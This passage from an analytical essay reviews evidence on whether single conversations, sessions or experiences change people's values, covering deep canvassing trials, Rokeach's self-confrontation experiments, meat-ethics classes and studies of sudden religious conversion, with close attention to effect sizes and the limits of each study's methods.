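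So the conversation's effect had outlasted the attack, but the margins of error on these gaps are about as large as the gaps themselves, and no gap appeared until the wording changed. Broockman and Kalla registered their reason for the change before they ran the six-week survey, so they were less likely to be explaining away a failure. The thermometer and the index are much stronger evidence.

### Later trials on a common scale

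Kalla told Retraction Watch that the two had since run "at least nine or 10 replications in various forms". The largest published set, from 2020, involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places. One of its three trials was about unauthorized immigrants and took place in Tennessee and California shortly before the 2018 elections, while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants. The other two were about transgender people.

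The table shows effects in standard deviations, averaged over all follow-ups. The first effects column covers everyone who came to the door or phone, including those who ended the conversation at once. The second estimates the effect on people who at least gave their first opinion.

| Trial | People reached, all groups | Follow-ups | Effect on all reached | Effect on those who talked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
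| Miami, transgender people | 501 | 3 days to 3 months | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Immigrants, with stories | 2,374 | 1 week to about 4.5 months | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Immigrants, without stories | (same trial) | (same) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Four cities, transgender people, personal stories and video | 1,858 | 1 week and 1 month | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Four cities, video story only | (same trial) | (same) | 0.08 | 0.10 |
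| Transgender people, by phone | 2,637 | 1 week and 1 month | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The later successful conversations were at most about half as effective as those in Miami. An effect of 0.22 SD would move someone in the middle of the scale past about 9 per cent of people, and an effect of 0.10 SD past about 4 per cent. If the effect on thermometer ratings shrank in the same proportion, the 10 points in Miami would become about 5 at the door and 4 by phone.

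Kalla and Broockman expected smaller effects because the Miami canvass had experienced organisers and the new groups had never done deep canvassing before. Chance may also have inflated the Miami result. Its margin of error was about half the estimated effect, so the true effect could have been as low as 0.08 SD. The later figures are a better guide for a campaign that trains new canvassers.

Most of the effect measured after a week seems to have lasted. In the immigration trial, support for inclusive policies was 0.11 SD higher after a week, 0.06 SD higher after a month and 0.08 SD higher after about four and a half months. The effect on prejudice was 0.07, 0.07 and 0.05 SD at the same points. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.05 SD, so the effects may have halved after the first week or not faded at all.

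Nobody knows how much of the initial effect lasted, though, because these voters weren't questioned when the canvasser left. If part of the effect had a half-life of four days, as the effect of presidential advertisements does, about 70 per cent of that part would have gone before the one-week survey. The effect of deep canvassing may therefore fade as much at first as that of other persuasion, and look more durable only because researchers start measuring it later.

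People's Action Institute reports a larger effect from a 2019 trial in Michigan, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, in which canvassers reached 2,838 voters. For every 100 conversations, about eight more people supported including undocumented immigrants in public health care, and the gain lasted at least five months. That gain of eight percentage points is at least 0.16 SD, but it was measured on the policy the canvassers had argued for, not on a broad index. Kalla and Broockman analyzed the data, but the report is the campaign's own account of its success.

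The evidence on votes is weaker. In July 2020 People's Action completed 695 phone conversations in support of Joe Biden, and about six days later Biden's margin among these voters had risen by 3.1 points. The campaign tried to call everyone on its list instead of choosing people at random, so those it reached may have differed from the rest. A gain measured in July is also weak evidence of how people voted in November, because the effect of the August visits in Ohio disappeared.

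A trial led by other researchers found less durable effects. In *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?*, Brock-Petroshius and Gilens (2025) tested more than 1,400 conversations about reducing the number of people in jail, held by canvassers in mostly white neighbourhoods of Los Angeles County. Conversations that discussed racism in the justice system and those that did not both raised support for the policy after a week. Limited effects remained after two months, according to Brock-Petroshius's dissertation, *Changing Dominant Carceral Attitudes*. But the effects held up poorly when people saw an opposing message, and little remained by six months.

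Researchers have also begun to use AI as the canvasser. In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a social media chatbot on prejudice against transgender people, partly because door-to-door work is expensive and cannot reach everyone. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues assigned 1,108 Americans to talk with an AI about either immigration or smartphones. Immediately afterwards, the immigration group was 0.12 SD less prejudiced and 0.14 SD more supportive of pro-immigration policies than the smartphone group. Human canvassers achieved about the same effect on this subject, but their figure is an average over the following months, when some of the effect had probably faded.

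### Which part of the conversation matters

The immigration trial directly tested the effect of the stories. One group of voters had the full conversation, including a question about a time when someone had shown them compassion. With another group, canvassers left out the stories but still asked for voters' views, corrected misconceptions and made the case for immigrants. The conversation without stories had no detectable effect, and the difference between the two versions was larger than chance would likely produce.

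The result also helps rule out demand effects. Both groups had talked with a friendly person who obviously supported immigrants, so both could have guessed what answers the canvassers hoped for, but only those who had exchanged stories gave different answers. One weakness is that the full conversations averaged 11 minutes and the others 5. In the four-city trial, however, conversations of about 8 minutes had roughly the same effect as ones of 10 or 11, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

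In Miami, Broockman and Kalla had stressed the voter's own story, because someone who remembers being judged for being different may better understand what a transgender person goes through. The four-city trial cast doubt on whether that story was needed. Some canvassers only showed and discussed a video in which a transgender woman describes how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's toilet until other customers stepped in. This had about the same effect as conversations that also included the voter's and canvasser's own stories.

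In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) followed this up with three field studies and a survey experiment. Leaving out the questions that prompted voters to tell stories did not weaken the effect, and hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group was enough to reduce prejudice durably. *Analogic perspective-taking and attitudes toward political organizations*, an experiment about a teachers' union, also found similar results whether people exchanged stories or only listened to one.

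This seems at odds with what canvassers noticed. Dave Fleischer, who founded the Leadership LAB, a canvassing programme in Los Angeles, told The Assembly that voters later remembered only what they themselves had said and that the canvassers were nice. Perhaps people forget the story that changed their minds but keep the new opinion, as Hill and colleagues supposed some viewers of election advertisements do.

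According to INDY Week, the one experiment in which Broockman and Kalla found no effect at all was about abortion. Many people's views on abortion depend on a moral principle, which a sympathetic story may do little to change. But this was only one trial, and the script may simply have been poor.

### Conversations between Democrats and Republicans

Canvassers have a script and some training. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, studied conversations between untrained strangers. They paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls of about 12 minutes and asked them to describe their perfect day. The researchers told some pairs that they supported opposing parties and did not tell the others. In all, 478 people had a conversation.

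Immediately afterwards, participants who knew whom they were talking to rated voters of the other party 9 points warmer than the uninformed group did, an effect of 0.34 SD. They were also more likely to think that the other side respected their own side. Three months later both effects had disappeared, and the estimate for warmth was −0.02 SD.

In a further experiment with 338 people, the perfect-day conversation again had a large immediate effect, of 0.41 SD. When Santoro and Broockman asked people what they liked about their own party, or disliked about the other one, they found no clear gain in warmth. This suggests that demand effects are not the whole explanation, since people asked to discuss politics could have guessed the purpose at least as easily. However, an awkward argument may have cancelled out any wish to please the researchers.

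To explain why the warmth faded, Santoro and Broockman point out that a chat about a perfect day gives people little new information to think through, and that they then return to the friends and news sources that made them dislike the other party. Someone who enjoys talking to one Republican about hiking may just conclude that this Republican is nice. In deep canvassing, which had lasting effects, canvassers talk about the group itself and ask voters what they make of the story.

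Part of the contrast may also come from the timing of the surveys. Santoro and Broockman measured warmth within minutes, while the canvassing studies waited at least three days. At three months, Santoro and Broockman's margin of error was roughly 0.2 SD, so they could have missed a lasting effect of 0.1 SD, about what deep canvassing achieves. Their experiment shows that most of a large immediate effect faded, but it can't show that casual conversation has a smaller lasting effect than deep canvassing.

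Other studies of conversations across party lines are more encouraging. CIVICA's *Bridging the divide* describes an experiment in which a single such conversation reduced hostility between the parties for at least three months. Levendusky and Stecula write in The Fulcrum's *Reducing hostility with cross-party conversations* that hostility fell by almost 20 per cent when they brought together more than 500 people in and around Philadelphia. Santoro and Broockman report that this effect lasted at least a week. However, the Philadelphia participants had first read an article about how much the parties agree on, so the conversation may not have caused the whole drop.

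### Do these conversations change values?

The main outcomes in these trials are all attitudes to groups and policies, and none of the trials used any of Schwartz's value questionnaires. A lasting rise in warmth towards transgender people could come from a greater concern for everyone's welfare or from a new view of that one group.

The canvassers were mostly trying to appeal to values people already had. Kalla and Broockman write that the aim was to "activate" inclusionary values, by which they mean making them more prominent in people's minds, and one part of People's Action's script is labelled "values activation". When Daniel asks Marta about a time she needed help, he assumes she already believes in helping people in trouble, and he wants her to apply that belief to refugees. If he succeeds, she may support the hostel for years without her values changing.

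The effect more likely lasts because voters learn something than because they are reminded of a value, since changes of emphasis faded quickly in the framing experiments. They may learn, for instance, that people like the woman in the video face a kind of unfairness that the voters already object to. Such learning would also explain why hearing a story from the other group matters more than telling one's own.

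Some results hint at a broader change. In the 2019 trial, for every 100 conversations about health care, five more people also supported giving undocumented immigrants food stamps, which the canvassers had not mentioned. People's Action Institute calls this a "broader worldview shift". But food stamps would help the same people in much the same way, so a better opinion of immigrants alone could explain the result. In the 2018 trial, the largest effect was on a question about compassion, which is closer to a value than support for legal status. However, the canvassers had just asked voters about compassion, and the question was part of an index on immigration.

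Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people who had talked about immigrants what they think about prisoners or disabled people. If universalism had become more important to them, those attitudes should improve too. Santoro and Broockman came closest to running such a test. They asked nine sets of questions related to democratic standards, such as whether people would still vote for a candidate of their own party who had broken democratic norms. They found no convincing change in any of the nine, even straight after the conversation, when warmth towards the other side had risen sharply.

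The people in these trials are also unusual. In Miami, fewer than 3 per cent of the voters who received a letter answered the first survey, and 27 per cent of those later came to the door. The 385 who answered the final survey were about 0.6 per cent of the original list, and the immigration trial ended with a similar share. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the groups fair, but only for people willing to answer both surveys and open the door to a stranger. Kalla and Broockman gave extra weight to under-represented kinds of voters, and the effects became, if anything, slightly larger. That corrects for age, race and how often people vote, but not for being more willing than one's neighbours to listen to a stranger, which is the difference most likely to matter.

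## Single sessions designed to change values

Deep canvassers mostly appeal to values voters already have. From 1966, Milton Rokeach, the psychologist who separated values from attitudes, tried to change the values themselves. In one short session, he used a questionnaire and two tables of figures, and reported that people still ranked their values differently more than a year later. That would be a larger and longer-lasting effect than any canvassing trial has found.

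### Self-confrontation, step by step

Rokeach called the procedure self-confrontation. *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974) describes the version that Rokeach used with students at Michigan State University. Suppose one of them is a white student named Paul.

Paul first ranks 18 values, such as a comfortable life, family security, salvation and wisdom, by their importance to him. He puts freedom fifth and equality eleventh. He then guesses how other students at the university would rank them.

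The experimenter shows Paul the real rankings of 298 students, who put freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter says that students apparently care far more about their own freedom than about other people's. Paul compares the students' list with his own.

Next, Paul answers a question about civil rights demonstrations. He sympathises with their aims but has never joined one. He then sees a second table, which shows how students with different answers ranked the two values:

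| Position on civil rights | Rank of freedom | Rank of equality |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, and had demonstrated | 6 | 5 |
| Sympathetic, but had not demonstrated | 1 | 11 |
| Not sympathetic | 2 | 17 |

The experimenter suggests that opponents of civil rights may want freedom for themselves and not care about other people's, while supporters want it for everyone. Finally, Paul marks whether he is satisfied with where he ranked each value. Nobody asks him to change anything. Students in the control group only rank their own values.

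The first table is misleading because it places freedom first based on its average position, which can happen even if few students put it first. In a later group at the same university, freedom's average position was about fifth. Paul is therefore typical, but the table makes him think he values freedom less than his peers do. This may explain why students ranked freedom higher after the session, even though the experimenter's remarks imply that they care too much about their own freedom.

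### Dissatisfaction with oneself

Psychologists already knew they could make people uncomfortable with an opinion by getting them to act against it or by revealing that people they respect disagree with it. Rokeach wanted instead to expose an existing contradiction that the person had not noticed. He also thought the contradiction had to involve the person's view of himself, not just two opinions.

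Paul could rank freedom six places above equality all his life without discomfort. But he thinks of himself as fair-minded, and the experimenter has just suggested that this ranking is selfish. According to the theory, Paul becomes dissatisfied with himself and moves equality up, because his self-image is harder to give up than the position of one value. His attitudes and behaviour should change later, since the theory holds that values govern both.

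On this account, McLellan writes, the experimenter can only bring out ideals that people have already absorbed from their society, and can't give them new ones. So the procedure should shift people only towards values that let them think well of themselves. *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change* (Grube, 1976) reports a direct experimental test of this prediction. If the prediction is right, no version of the session could shame Paul into caring less about equality unless he already thought caring less was admirable.

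### The results after more than a year

Rokeach's main experiment followed students for 15 to 17 months. The table shows how far the average answer had moved since the first session. It gives changes in the two values as places on the list, and changes in attitudes to civil rights as points on an attitude scale.

| | Treated, 3 weeks | Control, 3 weeks | Treated, 3–5 months | Control, 3–5 months | Treated, 15–17 months | Control, 15–17 months |
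|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 1.91 | 0.68 | 2.30 | 0.71 | 2.68 | 0.32 |
| Freedom | 1.48 | 0.20 | 1.16 | 0.21 | 1.59 | 0.22 |
| Support for civil rights | −0.46 | −0.69 | 2.09 | 0.20 | 2.79 | 0.86 |

At three to five months there were 197 students in the treated group and 169 in the control group. A year later, 176 and 147 of them answered again, so the two groups lost people at about the same rate.

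The effect on equality was therefore 1.23 places after three weeks and 2.36 places after 15 to 17 months. If students' rankings of equality were spread evenly over all 18 positions, the standard deviation would be 5.2 places and the effect at 15 to 17 months would be 0.45 SD. That is about four times the effect found in the later deep canvassing trials, and it was measured after a much longer interval.

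An effect that grows for a year is unusual, given how quickly the effects of advertisements and articles fade. Rokeach's theory allows for it, because dissatisfaction might keep changing students' values after the session, and the growth also fits the delay before attitudes to civil rights changed. But the growth may be due to chance. Rokeach compared each group with its own starting point instead of with the other group, and didn't publish how much the changes varied between students. If they varied about as much as in a later experiment at the same university, the margin of error on the final 2.36 places is about 0.8 places. That would be enough to show that the effect had lasted, but not that it had grown.

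His first experiment was less convincing. Treated students moved equality up by about 1.5 places, while the control group moved it up by 0.8 after three weeks and 0.4 after three months. The control group had only 47 and 32 people at those two follow-ups, so the differences between the groups could have been due to chance.

The follow-ups may also have helped the effect last. Students in the treatment group probably remembered what the experimenter had said about people who put equality low each time they ranked the 18 values again. Students in the control group did the same ranking but had heard no such remark, so part of the effect may come from a demand effect that each new questionnaire revived.

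Behaviour outside the experiment is better evidence on this point. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, invited the students by post to join, and those who had been through the session joined more often than the control group. Politeness does not easily explain the difference, because the students had no experimenter to please when they replied. McLellan reports that Rokeach observed behaviour of this kind for up to 21 months.

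### What the session needs in order to work

McLellan tested which parts of the procedure mattered. The experiment began with 300 white students, who ranked their values, had one of five sessions three weeks later and ranked the values again four weeks after that. To disguise the purpose of the last ranking, McLellan told them that their comments had led to an improved questionnaire. All but 13 stayed to the end. The figures show how many places higher each group then ranked the two values than the control group did, after adjustment for their first rankings.

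| What the session contained | Equality | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Own ranking, other students' rankings and the experimenter's interpretation | 1.87 | 0.88 |
| Other students' rankings and the interpretation | 0.82 | 1.42 |
| Own ranking and the interpretation | 0.28 | −0.20 |
| Own ranking and other students' rankings | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The full session worked again, but it had no detectable effect when either the figures on other students or the interpretation was left out. This is evidence against a pure demand effect, because students who heard the interpretation without the figures could also have guessed which answer the experimenter preferred. It doesn't establish that dissatisfaction with oneself caused the change. Paul learned from the figures that civil rights demonstrators ranked equality high, and on a campus around 1970 he may just have wanted to be more like them.

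Another Michigan State experiment, in 1970, changed the subject of the session. For some students, happiness replaced freedom but civil rights stayed. Six weeks later, they ranked equality 2.3 places higher than before, compared with 0.5 places higher in the control group. For others, the experimenter also replaced civil rights with labour unions, using real figures that showed a similar pattern. Those students ranked equality only 0.6 places higher, a change that could have been due to chance.

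So a contradiction between values and attitudes was not enough. The experimenter concluded that the accusation of selfishness over civil rights had caused the effect. A defender of Rokeach could reply that the theory expects this, because white students in 1970 were ashamed of seeming indifferent to Black people's rights but not of seeming indifferent to unions. The figures on unions were also less persuasive, because students who opposed unions ranked equality 13th, whereas opponents of civil rights ranked it 17th. Either way, such a session seems to need a subject on which people already feel they ought to be better than they are.

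In an experiment that McLellan summarises, the session worked as well face to face with one person as it did anonymously in a classroom, so being confronted in person did not make people more defensive. Several measures of personality, including dogmatism, did not predict who would change. In *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, Hollen got a similar effect without such a session. Students read a short text arguing that people should care more about "a world of beauty". They ranked it higher immediately afterwards, and those Hollen tested again a month later still did.

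McLellan explains Hollen's result by saying that the text also mentioned how other people ranked the value, and that students already thought of themselves as caring about nature. That may be right but, as McLellan concedes, none of these experiments measured how participants saw themselves. If an experimenter can infer people's self-image only after seeing whether they changed, the theory is hard to disprove.

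### Two failures

Waddell (1971), in *The Functional Relationship Between Values, Attitudes, and Black Militancy*, tried to make Black students at Southern University in Louisiana more militant. The session used rankings of two values, "a world at peace" and "black value system". Students committed to helping Black people had ranked peace 16th and the Black value system 2nd, while those without that commitment had ranked them 1st and 15th. The experimenter told participants that it was unrealistic to put peace first while Black people were oppressed.

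Waddell tested separate groups of students immediately, three weeks later and six weeks later. The students tested immediately showed the intended change in both values, but those tested at three and six weeks did not. McLellan dismisses the immediate change as a demand effect. He attributes the lack of lasting change to students being asked to give up peace, which most of them valued highly, whereas Rokeach had asked nobody to give up freedom. This explanation is reasonable, but McLellan proposed it after the result was known.

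Rokeach and McLellan first measured the effect after three or four weeks, so they can't say what share of any immediate change their students kept. Waddell also tested for an immediate effect and found an apparently successful change, but found no trace of it three weeks later.

The US Army tried a simpler version on new infantry officers. In *Self-Confrontation as a Means of Changing the Values and Behavior*, Pleban, Dyer and colleagues (1983) selected 178 officers who had given a low rating to national security, physical fitness or a sense of accomplishment. About half were told by letter that their peers and a group of successful senior officers rated that value higher. By the end of the 14-week course, fitness ratings on a seven-point scale had risen by one point in both groups, from 4.19 to 5.19 among officers who had received a letter about fitness and from 4.32 to 5.32 among those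 who had received no letter.

Both groups gained exactly one point. The researchers had chosen these officers for their low ratings, so regression to the mean would have raised their second ratings anyway, and the course may also have helped. Without a control group, the Army would have credited the letter with a large change in values.

The letter may have affected behaviour in one group. Officers who had rated accomplishment low and got a letter about it later received better marks for leadership in the field, and ran two miles in 14 minutes 28 seconds, 70 seconds faster than those who got no letter. However, these were the only two clear differences among 15 comparisons, and Pleban and colleagues advise caution. They also point out that the letter didn't explain what a low rating implied, because they were unsure and did not want to deceive anyone. McLellan's students hadn't changed either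 when they were given no interpretation.

### From the laboratory to television

Other researchers used self-confrontation to change habits. Pleban and colleagues cite studies in which it changed how teachers taught and how much people smoked. The most ambitious attempt was a half-hour television programme. In *The great American values test*, Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube (1984) studied how it affected viewers' behaviour as well as their beliefs.

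A broadcast reaches far more people than a classroom session but allows less experimental control. Viewers choose whether to tune in and whether to watch to the end, and those who watch half an hour about values may already care more about them. If they later give more to charity than their neighbours, the programme may not be the reason.

Most tests of self-confrontation date from the 1960s to the early 1980s. Later experimenters have used related methods to test Schwartz's circle of values. When they raised the importance of one set of values, compatible values also rose and opposing ones fell. This suggests that such a session changes more than the rating of a single word. But Bardi and Goodwin use the response to an experimental manipulation as their example of a temporary rather than long-term change in values. Nobody seems to have used a large sample and an analysis planned in advance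 to repeat Rokeach's follow-up of more than a year. His most striking result therefore still depends on data from students at one American university in the civil rights era.

### Classes about eating meat

More recent experiments record what people buy instead of using questionnaires about values. In Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer's *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes studied either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of giving to charity. They read an article, could watch a related video and then had a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant. This is a little more than one encounter, but the whole treatment took perhaps two hours.

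The researchers then looked at anonymised purchases on the students' campus meal cards. According to Scientific American, the students did not know about this at the time. This makes it very unlikely that they chose their meals to please the researchers (a demand effect).

Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports the early results. Among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, the share of meal-card spending that went on meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent and showed no sign of rising again during the two months of records. This drop of about an eighth could mean that everyone ate slightly less meat or that one student in eight gave it up. The records don't include what students ate off campus.

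Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer repeated the exercise with 730 students and reported the results in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. This time the reading was an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, and half the students also saw film from factory farms. Students again bought less meat.

Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Bustamante also used records of students' food purchases to test a talk about meat and climate change. Over the three years they tracked, students who had heard the talk continued to buy less meat than those who hadn't. This is the longest effect on recorded behaviour of any single session described so far.

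However, students could eat differently for three years without thinking differently for all that time. A student who avoids meat for a month after the talk finds out which other dishes are good, gets used to ordering them and perhaps starts eating with vegetarians. By the third year, habit and company could sustain the change even if the student had forgotten the talk. The session would still have had a lasting effect on behaviour, but it would only have had to start the change.

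### Changed values or old values applied to new facts?

Rachels's argument starts from a principle that almost every student already accepts, that it is wrong to cause pain without a good reason. Its other premises are that factory farms cause a great deal of pain and that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason. Someone who is convinced has learned something about farms and noticed what the principle implies. The same is true of the climate talk for anyone who already wants to prevent dangerous warming.

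One way to tell whether the students' values had changed would be to switch the canteen to meat from animals that had lived well and died painlessly. A student who had only applied an old dislike of cruelty should go back to eating meat, while one who had come to think that animals' lives matter in themselves should not. Both would order the beans in an ordinary canteen, so their purchases there can't show whether their values changed.

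Self-confrontation seems more likely to produce a real change of values, since Paul learns nothing about the condition of Black Americans or the effects of discrimination. He learns only how other students rank 18 words, and perhaps what one of those words means. McLellan notes that the labels are broad and ambiguous, and that people often feel they have ranked them almost at random. When Paul first ranked "equality", he may have been thinking of equal incomes. The experimenter then presented it as freedom for other people, which Paul had always wanted. If he moves it up the list for that reason, he has changed his ranking without changing his values.

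The best argument against this reading is that some students joined the NAACP, since a new understanding of a word would hardly make anyone join an organisation. But the session also told students that people who truly want freedom for all take part in the struggle for civil rights, so a student who had always believed in freedom for all could have joined for that reason alone. To show that equality itself had become more important to these students, Rokeach would have needed to test how they responded to an appeal from a cause the session had not covered, such as equal pay for women.

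## Sudden conversion and other transforming experiences

Rokeach's students moved equality two or three places up a list of 18 values, but some religious converts say that almost everything they cared about changed within minutes and stayed changed for the rest of their lives. If even a few of these accounts are accurate, a person's values can change much more in an hour than the averages from the canvassing trials suggest.

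### William James's converts

In Lecture 9 of *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), the American psychologist William James defined conversion as the process, "gradual or sudden", by which a divided and unhappy self becomes unified and happy through a firmer hold on religion. His next lecture, *Conversion—Concluded*, describes sudden cases, largely in the converts' own words.

One convert was an Oxford graduate, a clergyman's son, who was sometimes drunk for a week at a time. At three o'clock on 13 July 1886, he was reading a religious book because a friend wanted his opinion of it as literature. A Bible verse he had already read scores of times suddenly held his attention, and he felt God's presence in the room. The next day he came home drunk. He then prayed for the first time in twenty years. Nearly nine years after the conversion, he reported that he had never wanted alcohol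 or tobacco again.

Alphonse Ratisbonne, a French Jew with no religious belief, was visiting Rome in 1842. While waiting for a friend, he stepped into a church, had a vision of the Virgin Mary and came out a Catholic. He gave up his plans to marry, became a priest, founded a mission in Jerusalem and remained in the Church until his death more than forty years later.

Part of this may be a change of belief. Ratisbonne walked out of the church convinced that Catholicism was true, and a man who had always thought he should serve God if God existed might then become a priest without changing his values. The graduate's case is harder to explain this way, because he had known for years that drink was wasting his life before he stopped wanting it.

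### Quantum change

William Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico who worked on addiction, wondered whether sudden transformations also happened outside religion. He called them quantum changes. According to Guilford's page for *Quantum Change*, he and Janet C'de Baca asked in a local newspaper for stories of unexpected personal transformation, and many people replied. They interviewed 55 people, whose experiences had happened 11 years earlier on average, according to Miller in *Featured Research*.

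*The Landscape of Quantum Change* (Miller and C'de Baca, 2001) describes people who had gone through a sudden transforming experience. Most still remembered the date and time, and more than four in five said it had taken them completely by surprise. Some had a sudden insight into their lives. Others felt that something greater than themselves was acting on them, like the woman who heard a voice tell her she didn't have to drink any more, and stopped that day. Almost all thought the change was for the better, and they felt they could not go back.

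Miller and C'de Baca gave their participants a list of 50 values and asked which had mattered most to them before and after their experience. Spirituality & Health's *Anatomy of a Quantum Change* (2012) reports that spirituality rose from the bottom third of the list to first place for men and third for women. Achievement, adventure, comfort, fame, fun and power fell sharply among men, while fitting in, safety and self-control fell among women. Family became more central for men and less so for women. The Red Deer Advocate's *Life enjoys taking us by surprise* lists wealth as the men's top value before the experience.

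Miller describes a quantum change as turning a person's values "upside down". Taken literally, that would mean a reversal like the most extreme case in the Dutch panel.

Ten years after the interviews, the researchers spoke to 30 of the 55 people again, and none described returning to their old ways. Miller told Peat (2022), in *Leaving 'bah humbug' behind*, that the change had continued.

### Fifty stories and no denominator

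James and Miller both selected people who had already changed. James points out that all the conversions he quoted were permanent, but he had picked the striking ones. Miller's subjects were newspaper readers who wrote in about their transformations, so anyone whose awakening had worn off by the following week would have been left out.

Suppose a newspaper makes the same request in two towns and receives 50 letters from each. Every letter is true, and everyone who changed permanently has written one.

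| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| People who once had an overwhelming hour | 100 | 100,000 |
| Of these, changed for good | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, soon back to normal | 50 | 99,950 |
| Letters to the newspaper | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that such an hour changes someone for good | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |

The letters from the two towns could be identical. Interviewing the writers again ten years later doesn't help tell the towns apart either, because people in both towns who have kept a change for 11 years will probably keep it for another ten.

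Even the 50 may be too many. About half of Miller's interviewees told him they had been at one of the worst points of their lives. Regression to the mean could explain some of their recovery, and people who recover after a memorable night will naturally credit that night.

The "before" rankings are also doubtful, since people made them from memory, typically a decade later, when they already believed they had been a different person. That belief gave them a reason to remember their earlier selves as greedier than they were. Psychologists have the same problem with people who say that a trauma made them stronger. Taku and Shackelford (2024) describe a debate over whether the growth people report in hindsight matches the change researchers would find by measuring before and after.

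None of this makes the stories false. Ratisbonne's later life is documented, and one such case is enough to show that a few minutes can redirect a life. To find out how often that happens, researchers must also count the people who were moved and then went back to normal.

### What happened after the rallies

Evangelistic rallies come closer to providing that count. At the end of a meeting, the American preacher Billy Graham invited people to come forward and publicly commit to Christ, and the organisers took their names. In Seattle in May 1976, 18,136 people came forward.

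More than three years later, Graham's organisation surveyed a random sample of the people who had made a commitment at the rally. *How Effective Are City-Wide Crusades* reports the results, with statistical work by Firebaugh. Most of those who answered had been church members before the rally. Another 16 per cent said they were now members because of it, which would be about 2,900 people. Eighty-three per cent said the commitment had had a positive effect on their lives. Ministers at the churches that had received the most names thought the rally had had a lasting good effect on 67 per cent of the people sent to them.

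The 16 per cent figure is based only on the people who answered. Of the roughly 500 people in the sample, the organisation could find only 314, and 189 of those returned the form. If nobody else in the sample joined a church, the figure is about 30 in 500, or 6 per cent, which would mean 1,100 new members. An earlier study by Win Arn, whom Time's *What is the "bottom line"?* describes as a Graham admirer, asked ministers one year after the rally and arrived at 1,285 new members. Firebaugh thought that far too low, but it is within the range that the missing answers allow.

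So of every 100 people who came forward, between 6 and 16 probably belonged to a church three years later and gave the rally as the reason. The rate is higher among people who had no church to begin with, who usually made up about half of those who came forward at Graham's rallies, according to Christianity Today's *Washington Follow-Up*. If that held in Seattle, between an eighth and a third of them joined a church. The same article mentions two Nashville churches where more than 90 per cent of the people assigned to them became baptised members, but two churches picked from a whole city have the same weakness as the letters to the newspaper.

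The new members are a far smaller share of everyone who heard the sermon. Attendance figures count many people more than once. The Billy Graham Center records an attendance of 101,000 at Graham's 1959 rally in Wheaton, Illinois, but only about 60,000 individuals. If 200,000 different people heard Graham in Seattle, between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent of them joined a church as a result.

Some of the people who joined a church after the rally might have joined anyway. Firebaugh found that personal invitations brought more people to the rally than advertisements did, so many of those who came already knew a churchgoer. Joining a church is also different from changing one's values, because new friends and weekly services can keep people attending. Company may have similarly helped the students who ate less meat to keep doing so.

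James quotes a smaller follow-up of a hundred converts by the psychologist Edwin Starbuck. In it, 93 per cent of the women and 77 per cent of the men had backslid in some way, but only six people had given up the faith. Starbuck concluded that converts' feelings fluctuate while they go on identifying with the religious life. All hundred came from evangelical churches, though, so the sample probably missed many of those who had left.

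### What conversion changes

In the best-known review of the subject, *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) concluded that conversion has little effect on basic traits such as how outgoing or anxious someone is. It has more effect on people's goals, values, identity and sense of what life is for. For example, a quarrelsome atheist who converts to Christianity may start giving away a tenth of his income but remain quarrelsome.

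Most of the studies behind such conclusions compared converts with other people or asked converts to look back. A better design is to question a large group and wait for some of them to convert. C. Harry Hui of the University of Hong Kong and colleagues did this with 711 Chinese people between 2009 and 2012. Dolan (2018) reports that 46 of the 455 who were not Christians at the start became Christians, and that the researchers linked conversion to changes in psychological symptoms and personal values. This is better evidence than memoirs, but it comes from only 46 converts, and other events during those three years could have contributed to the changes. In 2024, Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, in *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion*, still judged earlier research on such changes inconclusive.

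Age probably matters as well. Religious changes peak at about 15 or 16, according to work cited in *Longitudinal study of religious and spiritual transformation in adolescents attending Young Life* (2014). Teenagers' values are also less settled than adults'.

### How sudden is a sudden conversion?

Ratisbonne's vision took a few minutes, but he had earlier contact with Catholicism. His elder brother had become a Catholic priest, and a friend in Rome had tried to convert him in two or three conversations. Ratisbonne treated these as a joke, but he agreed to wear a religious medal and read a short prayer, which stayed in his head for days. The night before the vision, he dreamed of a black cross. The Oxford graduate had lived for eight years in his father's rectory. Another convert in James's lecture had been going to revival meetings on and off for two weeks.

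James explained sudden conversions by "subconscious incubation", in which motives build up unnoticed until they break into awareness. Later researchers have put even more emphasis on gradual change. In *Conversion*, Rambo (1989) treats conversion as a process that depends on a person's culture, relationships and religious surroundings. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) found no strong differences between spiritual converts and people who had become more religious without converting.

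It is hard to say how often a long build-up comes first, because converts learn how a conversion is supposed to go. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, questioned 652 London Methodists, and every one said the change had happened in a moment. But Methodists taught that salvation required a crisis of this kind, so a member whose faith had grown slowly had reason to look for a single moment. Miller's interviewees had no such doctrine to follow, and most were surprised by the change, but James's theory also predicts that people won't see it coming.

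The change may also take a long time to finish. John Newton, the slave-ship captain who later wrote "Amazing Grace", made several more slaving voyages after the experience that inspired the hymn.

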